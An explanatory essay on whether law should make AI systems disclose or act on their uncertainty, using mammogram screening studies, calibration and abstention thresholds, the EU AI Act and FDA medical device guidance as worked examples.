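# Should Regulation Require AI Systems to Disclose or Act on Uncertainty?

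## What it means to disclose uncertainty or to act on it

AI systems make mistakes, and it is often possible to estimate beforehand which outputs are more likely to be wrong. An output's uncertainty is how likely it is to be wrong, given what the system and its makers know. A law could require that people be told about this uncertainty. It could also require action on it, such as having the system decline to answer and a person take the case. The choice comes up in the EU's AI Act and in the rules for medical devices and for the models banks use to estimate risk.

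Breast cancer screening shows what the choice involves. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and nearly all of the exams are normal. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and her colleagues ran an AI system on 41,469 old exams from Utrecht. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how the system estimated the probability of cancer for each exam and how uncertain that estimate was. If the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual; otherwise, the system's verdict was final and no radiologist read it.

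In one exam, the system gave a 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer a cancer score of 40, too low for AI reading alone to have recalled her. But the uncertainty estimate was 0.86, which counted as uncertain, so the combined strategy would have sent her exam to the radiologists, both of whom had flagged it at the time. A 52-year-old woman whose exam showed an early, non-invasive cancer had a cancer score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the system would have cleared her. One of her two radiologists had also passed the exam as normal. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the combined strategy would have missed because the AI was wrongly classed as certain. Overall, the system handled 38% of exams alone, and the cancer detection rate was nearly the same, at 6.6 per 1,000 exams against 6.7 for ordinary double reading.

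### Four things a rule could demand

The weakest requirement would be a general notice, which is a warning, the same for every output, that the system may be inaccurate. Many chatbots display one near the text box. Such a notice takes almost no effort to add, but it would have been as correct for the other 41,468 exams as for the 67-year-old's mammogram, so it gives a radiologist no reason to look longer at one exam than at another.

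Declared accuracy is a performance figure for the whole system, which the provider (whoever makes the system or puts it on the market) measures in testing and states in its documents. The figure can be very informative or nearly useless, depending on which one the provider picks. The Utrecht exams contained 366 cancers, counting those that surfaced between screening rounds, so few that a program calling every exam normal would have been 99.1% accurate. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of healthy exams correctly cleared. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a system from the Berlin company Vara on exams from two German sites it had never seen. It caught 84.6% of the cancers and cleared 91.3% of the healthy exams.

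Even well-chosen averages hide differences between cases. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) object in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* that overall accuracy leaves out the nature, origin and severity of errors. They cite face recognition, which performs much worse on darker skin. In the Dutch study, the system's AUC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 where it was uncertain. (AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random exam with cancer above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A hospital that saw only the pooled figure would not know that the system was much better on some of its patients than on others.

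A rule could instead demand a confidence score, a number meant to give the chance that a particular output is right. Mammogram software mostly doesn't provide one. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Harvard Medical School, told Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, that standard tools give a cancer score without any information about how reliable it is. In principle, a cancer score can be converted into a confidence score. If a system puts the chance of cancer at 3% and calls the exam normal, its implied confidence is 97%. But that works only if the 3% is accurate, and Verboom notes that neural networks, the kind of model behind these tools, tend to be overconfident. Bahl's group tested a coarser form of disclosure that sorts results into reliable positives, reliable negatives, and an uncertain zone in which the software suggests that radiologists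 rely on their own judgement. The radiologist still reads every exam and can ignore the zones.

The most demanding requirement is abstention with deferral, in which the system gives no output when its confidence is too low and the case passes to a person or another procedure. Leibig and colleagues' simulation on old data shows why people find this attractive. Working alone, the Vara system did worse than the average radiologist, who caught 87.2% of the cancers and cleared 93.4% of the healthy exams. When the system decided only the exams it was confident about and referred the rest, the combination beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and 1.0 on specificity, and the system correctly cleared 63% of exams by itself. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident verdict, and Vara funded the study.

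In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for a system that reports "clearly normal" mammograms without a radiologist reading them, though the company does not expect screening programmes to adopt it straight away. Every other exam still goes to at least one radiologist, and the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The system can abstain on a whole screening site as well as on a single exam. If detection rates, recall rates or other daily signals at a site drift outside set limits, all of its exams go back to human reading.

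The four demands are not cumulative, because a rule can require a system to act on its uncertainty without disclosing it. A system needs an internal confidence score to abstain, but nobody has to see that score. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the radiologist received the referred exams with no indication of the AI's assessment. A rule can also require disclosure and leave any action to the person who receives the information.

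### Noisy cases and unfamiliar cases

A system can be uncertain for two reasons. One is noise in the case itself, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A small tumour behind dense breast tissue may look the same on an image as healthy tissue, and even a system with unlimited training images would have to guess. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the system has learned from too few similar cases. The women in the German data were aged 50 to 70, so a system trained on them has little relevant data for a woman of 45. Vara itself lists new hardware, new sites and wider screening age ranges among the reasons performance drifts after launch.

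The remedies differ too. More training data should reduce a lack of knowledge, but it does nothing for noise. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that taking another measurement can help with noise. For a tumour hidden by dense tissue, that might mean an ultrasound or an MRI scan. The deployer, meaning the hospital or other body using the system in its own work, can therefore often deal with noise by ordering another test. Gaps in the training data are mostly for the provider to fix.

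A rule that requires only "a confidence score" can easily miss the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a model has learned. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), most machine-learning models account for noise in some way, but fewer capture this second kind of uncertainty. A score that reflects only noise could be appropriately low for a blurry image but far too high for a clear image from a scanner that was not in the training data. Providers can estimate both kinds, for instance by training several copies of a model and checking where their outputs differ, but they have to choose to do so.

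Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (noise) or epistemic (missing knowledge) depends on the setting. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, notes that neither category is absolute, since changing the setting can turn one into the other. Uncertainty about the hidden tumour is aleatoric if the mammogram is the only test available, and epistemic if an MRI is available too. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) formalises this point, treating uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and describes a lack of knowledge that no amount of ordinary data can remove. For example, a clinic that learns the true outcome only for women it recalls could screen a million more and still not find out how often it wrongly sends women home. Following up even a few of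 the women it sends home would start to provide that information. The paper uses three categories, while most of the field uses two, and *Position* (2026) reports that definitions of epistemic uncertainty still vary from author to author. Anyone drafting a rule about "reducible uncertainty" would have to specify what could reduce it and at whose expense.

### Calibration and coverage

A numerical confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. In a calibrated system, for example, about 90% of the outputs scored at 90% are right. Calibration is measured over many outputs, so a single mammogram cannot confirm or refute it. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers instead of abstaining, which was 38% in the Dutch study.

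An invented example shows how calibration and coverage work together. A calibrated system assigns 98% confidence to its answers in 700 of 1,000 cases, 85% in 200 and 60% in 100. Because it is calibrated, anyone can work out the errors in advance: 2% of 700 is 14, 15% of 200 is 30, and 40% of 100 is 40. If the system answers everything, it makes 84 errors, a rate of 8.4%.

The system could also have an abstention threshold, a confidence score below which it must abstain. With a threshold of 80%, it drops the 100 cases with the lowest confidence and gives 900 answers with 44 errors, or 4.9%. With a threshold of 90%, it drops the next 200 as well and gives 700 answers with 14 errors, or 2%. Avoiding each error takes more abstentions as the threshold rises. The first 100 abstentions remove 40 errors, or one for every 2.5 abstentions, while the next 200 remove 30, or one for about every 6.7.

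The 2% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the cases the system answered. People still have to answer the other 300. The system would have got 230 of those right, about 77%, so deferral reduces total errors only if people do better than that on cases selected for being hard.

Calibration alone also doesn't make a system's scores useful for abstention. Suppose another system gives all 1,000 cases the same score, 91.6%, and is right on 916 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 90% lets every case through, including all 84 errors, and a threshold of 92% stops every case. A rule that tested only for calibration would still pass this system. Abstention requires scores that rank the likely errors lowest. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on systems that abstain, Rabanser (2025) separates the sources of the gap between real systems and an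 ideal one, and finds that calibration alone cannot fix a bad ranking.

### Where the threshold comes from

Why 90%, though, and not 80% or 99%? The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, and the reasoning takes two lines. Say that an error costs c and an abstention costs a, in any unit, with correct answers costing nothing. For a case with confidence p, answering goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Abstaining costs a every time. Answering is therefore the cheaper option when

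(1 − p)c < a, which rearranges to p > 1 − a/c.

This is Chow's rule. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention (c = 10, a = 1), the system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 90%. If an error is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%, and if it is only twice as bad, to 50%. Here are the 1,000 cases again, with the total cost of each policy when an abstention costs 1:

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Total cost if c = 2 | Total cost if c = 5 | Total cost if c = 10 |
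|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 84 | **168** | 420 | 840 |
| 80% | 900 | 44 | 188 | **320** | 540 |
| 90% | 700 | 14 | 328 | 370 | **440** |

In each column, Chow's rule picks the policy with the lowest loss. The system, including its accuracy and calibration, is the same in every column. Only the judgment of how bad an error is changes, and that changes the best policy from "answer everything" to "abstain on 300 cases".

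The rule works if the scores place each case on the correct side of the threshold, even if they are otherwise inexact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 80%, where it makes no difference whether the true probability lies above 88% or above 96%, since the system answers either way. If the scores put cases on the wrong side, the rule is no longer optimal, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for scores that are estimated from data and therefore inexact. Nearly all scores used in practice are of this kind. Suppose the system in the example were overconfident and scored its 200 middling cases at 95% when it was right on only 85% of them. With the threshold at 90%, it would answer those cases too, making 44 errors instead of 14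 and raising the total cost from 440 to 540, while still complying with the threshold.

When a system defers a case such as a mammogram to a person, that person may also get it wrong, so the system should answer more often when the person is more error-prone. If the person's time counts as a loss of t, an error counts as a loss of c, and the person errs with probability h, the expected loss from deferring is t + hc. The system should then answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − h − t/c. With c = 10 and t = 1, that threshold is 80% if the person is wrong one time in ten, compared with 90% if human error is ignored.

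The other is that some errors are worse than others. Missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back for a second look. Suppose, for illustration, that we assign a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 5 to a needless recall and 1 to a radiologist's reading. By the same arithmetic, the system should call an exam normal only when it is more than 99% confident, and recall a woman only when it is more than 80% confident that she has cancer. A single legal threshold of 90% would be too low for calling exams normal and too high for recalls. Leibig and colleagues used two separate thresholds. The loss from abstaining can also vary from case to case, since sending an exam to a second reader is easy in a city hospital with radiologists to spare and difficult where there are none. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule in a form that allows for this variation.

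The data can't settle how bad each of these outcomes is. Somebody has to decide, and the outcomes affect different people. A missed cancer harms the patient, an abstention adds work for radiologists and expense for whoever pays them, and a needless recall frightens a healthy woman for some time. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* estimates the tradeoff using 122,969 Norwegian exams that an AI system scored from 1 to 10. Clearing every exam scored 5 or below without a human reading would have halved the reading and lowered the share of exams with a detected cancer from 0.61% to 0.60%. Clearing every exam scored below 10 would have lowered detection to 0.53% and recalls from 3.2% to 1.2%. On that many exams, the second option means roughly 100 fewer cancers found at screening and 2,500 fewer women called back, most of whom would have turned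 out to be healthy. An engineer can calculate both figures, but whether the exchange is acceptable is not an engineering question. A legislature that writes 90% into a rule has decided that one error is as bad as ten abstentions, even if nobody in the room put it that way.

A cut-off score also doesn't transfer well from one set of exams to another. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an earlier study on different exams, also used scores from 1 to 10. Clearing every exam that scored 5 or below saved 47% of the reading, much as in Norway, but it also cleared 7% of the cancers that radiologists would otherwise have had the chance to see. A stricter cut-off of 2 lowered that share to 1% but saved only 17% of the reading.

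For now, the people who build and test these systems mostly make the choice. Verboom's team set its thresholds on one half of the Utrecht exams and tested them on the other. Leibig and colleagues looked for the setting that caught the most cancers without adding false alarms, a defensible priority but also a value judgement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, Vara's monitoring software sets the certified product's operating point at each site, which is the threshold that determines which exams no radiologist will see. National screening guidelines still govern whether a programme may use this autonomous mode.

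## What the EU AI Act requires on accuracy and uncertainty

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. It does not require systems to attach a confidence score to each output or set a confidence level below which they must abstain.

The Act directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, for instance in education, employment or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check before sale. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give MRI scanners as an example of such a product and think that software for detecting melanoma would probably qualify too. By the same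 reasoning, so would software that reads mammograms.

### Articles 13, 14 and 15

A high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no minimum figure or specific metric, though the Commission must encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

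Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission's request for technical standards defines "accuracy" as a system's ability to perform its intended task, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. A provider can therefore report sensitivity or another measure instead of the share of correct answers.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing abstention in its paragraph on errors. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Passing uncertain mammograms to a radiologist could be part of such a plan. But redundancy is optional, and a provider could choose a form of it that has nothing to do with uncertainty.

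Article 13 comes closer to requiring disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe performance on specific groups "when appropriate" and help deployers interpret the output "where applicable". A screening provider would presumably have to list the causes of drift that Vara names, such as new hardware and wider age ranges. A radiologist could then learn from the manual that the system is less reliable for women under 50. That would help with the 45-year-old, but not with a 60-year-old who was examined on a familiar scanner and has a tumour behind dense tissue.

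Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* page qualifies all of these requirements with "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider doesn't have to flag which outputs need a second look.

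One could reasonably argue that nobody can "correctly interpret" a cancer score without knowing how reliable it is, and a regulator might accept that argument for some systems. But Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and the matching duty in Article 13 applies only where relevant. A provider with a clear manual and a good training course could plausibly say it had done enough.

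The Act does make human checking compulsory for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can be used to pick faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule applies regardless of the system's confidence, so a match at 99% needs the same check as one at 60%. EU or national law can waive the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

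### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that authorities could impose fines of up to €15 million from August 2027, the last date in the original timetable. The EU has since changed that timetable through a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include mammogram software. The accuracy requirements did not change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates above the same wording.

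According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards were part of the reason compliance was harder than lawmakers had expected. The law also lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements for products whose safety rules already give equivalent protection. For some products, the accuracy requirement that applies in practice may therefore come from sector-specific law.

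### The missing accuracy standard

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Following a standard is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy as one of them.

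The first to reach the Official Journal, in October 2026, was about quality management, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. Accuracy is much further behind. In April, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to share a standard with robustness, as Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. Accuracy has since become Part 4. The German standards body opened its project for that part on 4 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft. (Its catalogue still has DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.)

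It is still unknown whether the accuracy standard will cover uncertainty. The short abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector, but does not mention uncertainty. The human oversight part is further along, and its draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The draft's contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on testing for automation bias, alerts that trigger human intervention and help with interpreting outputs, but none that names uncertainty or confidence. The clauses on alerts would be a natural place to cover uncertainty, since a low confidence score is an obvious reason to alert someone.

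Outsiders have trouble influencing any of this early on. Projects stay confidential until a public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The enquiry may also come too late to change the first edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, to save time, that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Comments on a standard that skips the vote have to wait for the next version. If the accuracy standard takes that route, a hospital that asks for confidence scores at the enquiry stage won't get them in the first edition.

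### What "accurate enough" leaves open

Even a finished standard would probably leave the hardest decisions to providers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out a procedure, because standards bodies tend to avoid contested value judgements and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. They say that deciding whether a system is accurate enough means choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

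Their running example is melanoma detection. Invented numbers show how much a comparison between two systems depends on the metric. Suppose each system checks 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. System A catches 95 of the melanomas and raises 900 false alarms, while System B catches 60 and raises 100.

| Metric | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 91.0% | **98.6%** |
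| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | 9.5% | **37.5%** |
| F1 score (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0.17 | **0.46** |
| Sensitivity (share of melanomas caught) | **95.0%** | 60.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | **93.0%** | 79.5% |

System B does better on three of the five metrics, but it misses 40 melanomas while A misses 5. Choosing A would find 35 more cancers but cause 800 more false alarms, about 23 for each extra cancer found. Whether A is the better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is, as with the abstention threshold. A provider can build that judgment into a metric by weighting one kind of error more heavily. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this assumes a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

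Combined metrics such as the F1 score also make the judgement harder for an auditor to see, so the paper favours reporting the separate figures. Someone still has to make that judgement when setting a pass mark for each figure.

The third choice, how to measure, affects how uncertain the declared figure is. If a system catches 85 of 100 melanomas in a test, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%. If it catches 850 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 83% to 87%. A provider could declare 85% in either case, and Article 15 does not explicitly require it to give the range. The make-up of the test data also matters. A provider may balance its test images by sex and by ethnicity separately and still have too few from Black women to notice that the system does badly on them.

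How accurate a system must be depends on what it is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner spots something suspicious. Software that replaced the dermatologists' checks would have to outperform the dermatologists. A lower standard might be enough if the same software only supported the general practitioners.

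The Act requires providers to list and justify their metrics and to document the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. In most cases, however, providers assess their own compliance, and neither the Act nor existing standards specify how to justify a metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses. That seems right for a law that covers both schools and border control, but it is less convincing for a single task, such as checking moles, where a regulator could at least name the metrics that every provider has to report.

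### A proposal for general-purpose models

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova want the EU to go further for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, by requiring developers to include uncertainty estimation in training and evaluation. Users would then get a confidence estimate with the output. A system could log low-confidence answers for later review or decline to give them.

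They present this partly as a way to meet existing duties. Confidence estimates would help the human overseers required by Article 14 spot likely errors, and the technical documentation could include plots of the model's calibration. Uncertainty estimation fits these duties well, but that only shows it would be one way to comply. Articles 13 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, so they cover a general-purpose model only when it is part of one. Providers of other general-purpose models have separate duties, mostly on documentation.

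Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge that the idea has weaknesses. For example, large language models often give similarly high confidence to correct and incorrect answers. Their suggestion that confidence scores could also expose misuse, such as requests for fake news, is weaker because a false story can consist largely of statements the model would score as likely.

Their main worry is a side effect of the Act. The law treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer then has extra duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Estimating uncertainty often takes more computation, so a developer that did it to make a model safer could push the model over the threshold and into stricter regulation.

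How much computation uncertainty estimation adds depends on the method. The most popular method is an ensemble, which means training several copies of the model, typically five. If one copy takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, five take 1.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold if all five count. Counted that way, five copies would push any model that takes between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations on its own over the threshold. Some single-network methods add only about 10%, so they would do this only to models already above roughly 9.1 × 10²⁴. But those methods don't suit every task, and some work only for classification, where the system picks from fixed categories.

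Another common method, Monte Carlo dropout, barely raises the problem. It runs one model 10 to 50 times on the same input, switching off random parts of the model each time, and measures how much the answers vary. The legal threshold counts training computation, but nearly all of this method's extra computation happens after training, each time the model produces an answer.

The dilemma no longer matters much for today's largest models. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova placed GPT-4 in the systemic-risk class in 2024, and developers have trained larger models since. More computation doesn't change the classification of a model already in that class. Its developer has to notify the Commission and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related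 to AI Act obligations*.

The problem could still affect a smaller developer that is just below the threshold and wants to train an ensemble. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova raise the remedy of not counting computation used for uncertainty estimation. That would remove the legal penalty, but the developer would still have to train five models instead of one and run all five for every answer.

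## What medical device rules require

Medical device rules cover declared accuracy in more detail than the AI Act does. They contain few requirements about the uncertainty of a single output, although US regulators have authorised at least one device that withholds its result when the image quality is too poor.

### What the labelling should contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can be sold in the United States. Its main advice on AI devices is a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The advice isn't binding, so a provider can meet the law in another way.

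Under the draft, a device's labelling (its packaging, manual and other accompanying text) should report performance figures such as sensitivity and specificity, each with a confidence interval. The interval is the range in which the true figure plausibly lies, given the size of the test. The provider in the melanoma example could then not declare 85% without revealing whether the figure came from a small test or a large one. A confidence interval describes average performance and is the same for every patient, unlike a confidence score.

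The FDA also wants separate figures for different patient groups, hospitals and types of equipment, and a description of all known limitations. For example, the training data may include only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. That might not justify a formal warning, but a doctor would want to know it when the software suggests that diagnosis.

The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a device does and how well it works. The card describes fictional software that looks for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In the example, the provider tested the software on 25,000 patients in five health systems.

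| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 82.9% to 85% |
| Specificity | 83% | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 55.3% | 54.1% to 56.4% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 95.4% | 95.1% to 95.7% |

The last two rows give the chance that a result is right, somewhat like a confidence score, but every positive result gets the same 55%, whether the ECG is borderline or obviously abnormal.

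The 55% also depends on how common the disease is. In the FDA's example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have Disease X. The software catches 168 of them and raises 136 false alarms among the other 800, so 168 of 304 positive results are right. In a clinic where only 50 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would catch 42 and raise about 162 false alarms at the same sensitivity and specificity, so only about 21% of its positive results would be right. The narrow interval in the table doesn't cover this difference, because it allows only for chance in who took part in the test.

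The draft's list of labelling contents does not include a confidence score for each output. The FDA values information about the uncertainty of outputs mainly because it helps the agency's own reviewers interpret those outputs. One way to supply this information is to measure the same patient several times and report how much the output varies. This would reveal inconsistent outputs but not an error that the software repeats every time. A device's public summary should also describe the statistical confidence of its predictions "as applicable", which gives providers a lot of discretion over what to include.

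In an appendix, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, and it mentions poor performance in some groups of patients. If software misses most cancers in one group, the provider may therefore have to fix the software or narrow its approved use, even if the manual fully describes the problem.

The draft is almost two years old. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which runs through September 2027.

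The EU's rule is binding but much shorter. Under Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and the provider must state their limits of accuracy. This works well for a thermometer, which might be accurate to within a tenth of a degree. It is less clear what the "limits" are for software that labels a mammogram normal or suspicious. Sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals would be a sensible answer, but the regulation doesn't specify this.

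### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted certain decision-support software from device regulation in the United States by removing it from the legal definition of a device. Disclosure is one of the conditions of the exemption. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains how the agency has interpreted the exemption since it revised its guidance in January 2026.

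The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so software that reads mammograms or ECGs fails however much it discloses. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and certain test results. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

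To meet the last condition, the provider should explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns". A missing blood test would presumably count as an unknown. This comes closer than the labelling advice to disclosing uncertainty about a particular case, but a sentence of text could satisfy it without a calculated probability.

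The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to review the software's advice. People rely more on automated advice in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions generally fails the condition. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device. Both versions could display the same information about their limits, but the doctor has a realistic chance to use it only with the longer-term prediction.

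The guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Strictly, such software fails the condition about supporting judgement, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One drawback is that a single diagnosis hides doubt that a list of three would show the doctor, and the software could be wrong to treat the alternatives as negligible.

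A separate federal rule covered predictive tools built into electronic health records. From January 2025, developers of certified record systems had to let users see "source attributes" for these tools, including their purpose, training data, test results and known risks. The attributes described each tool as a whole and did not include a confidence score for each prediction. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package.

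### A device that withholds its result

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, it refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If they aren't, it gives no result, and the staff can retake them or refer the patient.

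Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company behind it. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Specialist photographers also took more elaborate images of each participant's eyes, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded without using the software. Before the trial, the researchers set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

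The device detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be a little under the goal. About 96% of participants got a usable result.

The remaining 4% or so got no result, and the sensitivity and specificity figures exclude them. In its 2025 draft, the FDA warns about this kind of omission. A quality check may reject images that are clear enough but difficult to classify, which makes the device look more accurate and leaves more patients than necessary without a result.

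The FDA illustrates the problem with two imaginary skin-disease devices that share a diagnostic model but have different quality checks. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people have the disease, and the model catches 95% of the 800 easy cases and 50% of the 200 hard ones. Device B accepts every photograph and catches 860 people, a sensitivity of 86%. Device A's quality check rejects all 200 hard cases, and the device catches 760 of the 800 it accepts, so its provider can report a sensitivity of 95%.

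The FDA recommends counting the cases the device rejects and then assuming, as a worst case, that it would have got all of them wrong. On that assumption, Device A's sensitivity falls to 76%, 10 percentage points below Device B's. The agency's draft also recommends examining the rejected cases to see whether the images really were bad.

The same test sharply lowers IDx-DR's sensitivity. Out of 1,000 patients, about 961 would get a result. If roughly 24% of them had the disease, as in the trial, the device would detect about 201 of 231 cases. Counting all 39 patients without a result as missed cases brings sensitivity down to about 75%. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because most of those 39 patients probably don't have the disease and a clinic can send them to a specialist. But the calculation shows how much depends on what happens after the device abstains. Clinics with worse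 lighting or equipment may also get far fewer usable results, as happened with a different retinopathy system in Thailand.

In the FDA's own example model card, the Disease X software shows an error message if an ECG fails its quality checks, and the imaginary study excluded recordings with missing or corrupt data. The card does not give the share of patients who would get the error message. A hospital choosing between two such products would need to know how often each one gives a result, as well as how accurate it is.

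IDx-DR's quality check is also narrower than the confidence thresholds in the mammogram studies, because it screens out poor photographs but not unfamiliar cases.

The FDA attached "special controls" to the authorisation. These are binding requirements for every device of that type, including later products from other companies. Providers must test sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under realistic conditions, and give a confidence interval for every figure. They must also measure how much performance varies with the user and the camera, train users to take good images, and test whether the training works.

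The labelling must explain what affects image quality, summarise the device's performance with confidence intervals, and warn that patients need follow-up care. Confidence intervals were therefore compulsory for this type of device long before the 2025 draft recommended them for everyone. The controls don't set a quality or confidence level below which the device must abstain, or a minimum share of patients who must get a result. The provider chose to design the device to withhold results when images were poor, and the FDA reviewed that choice as part of the product.

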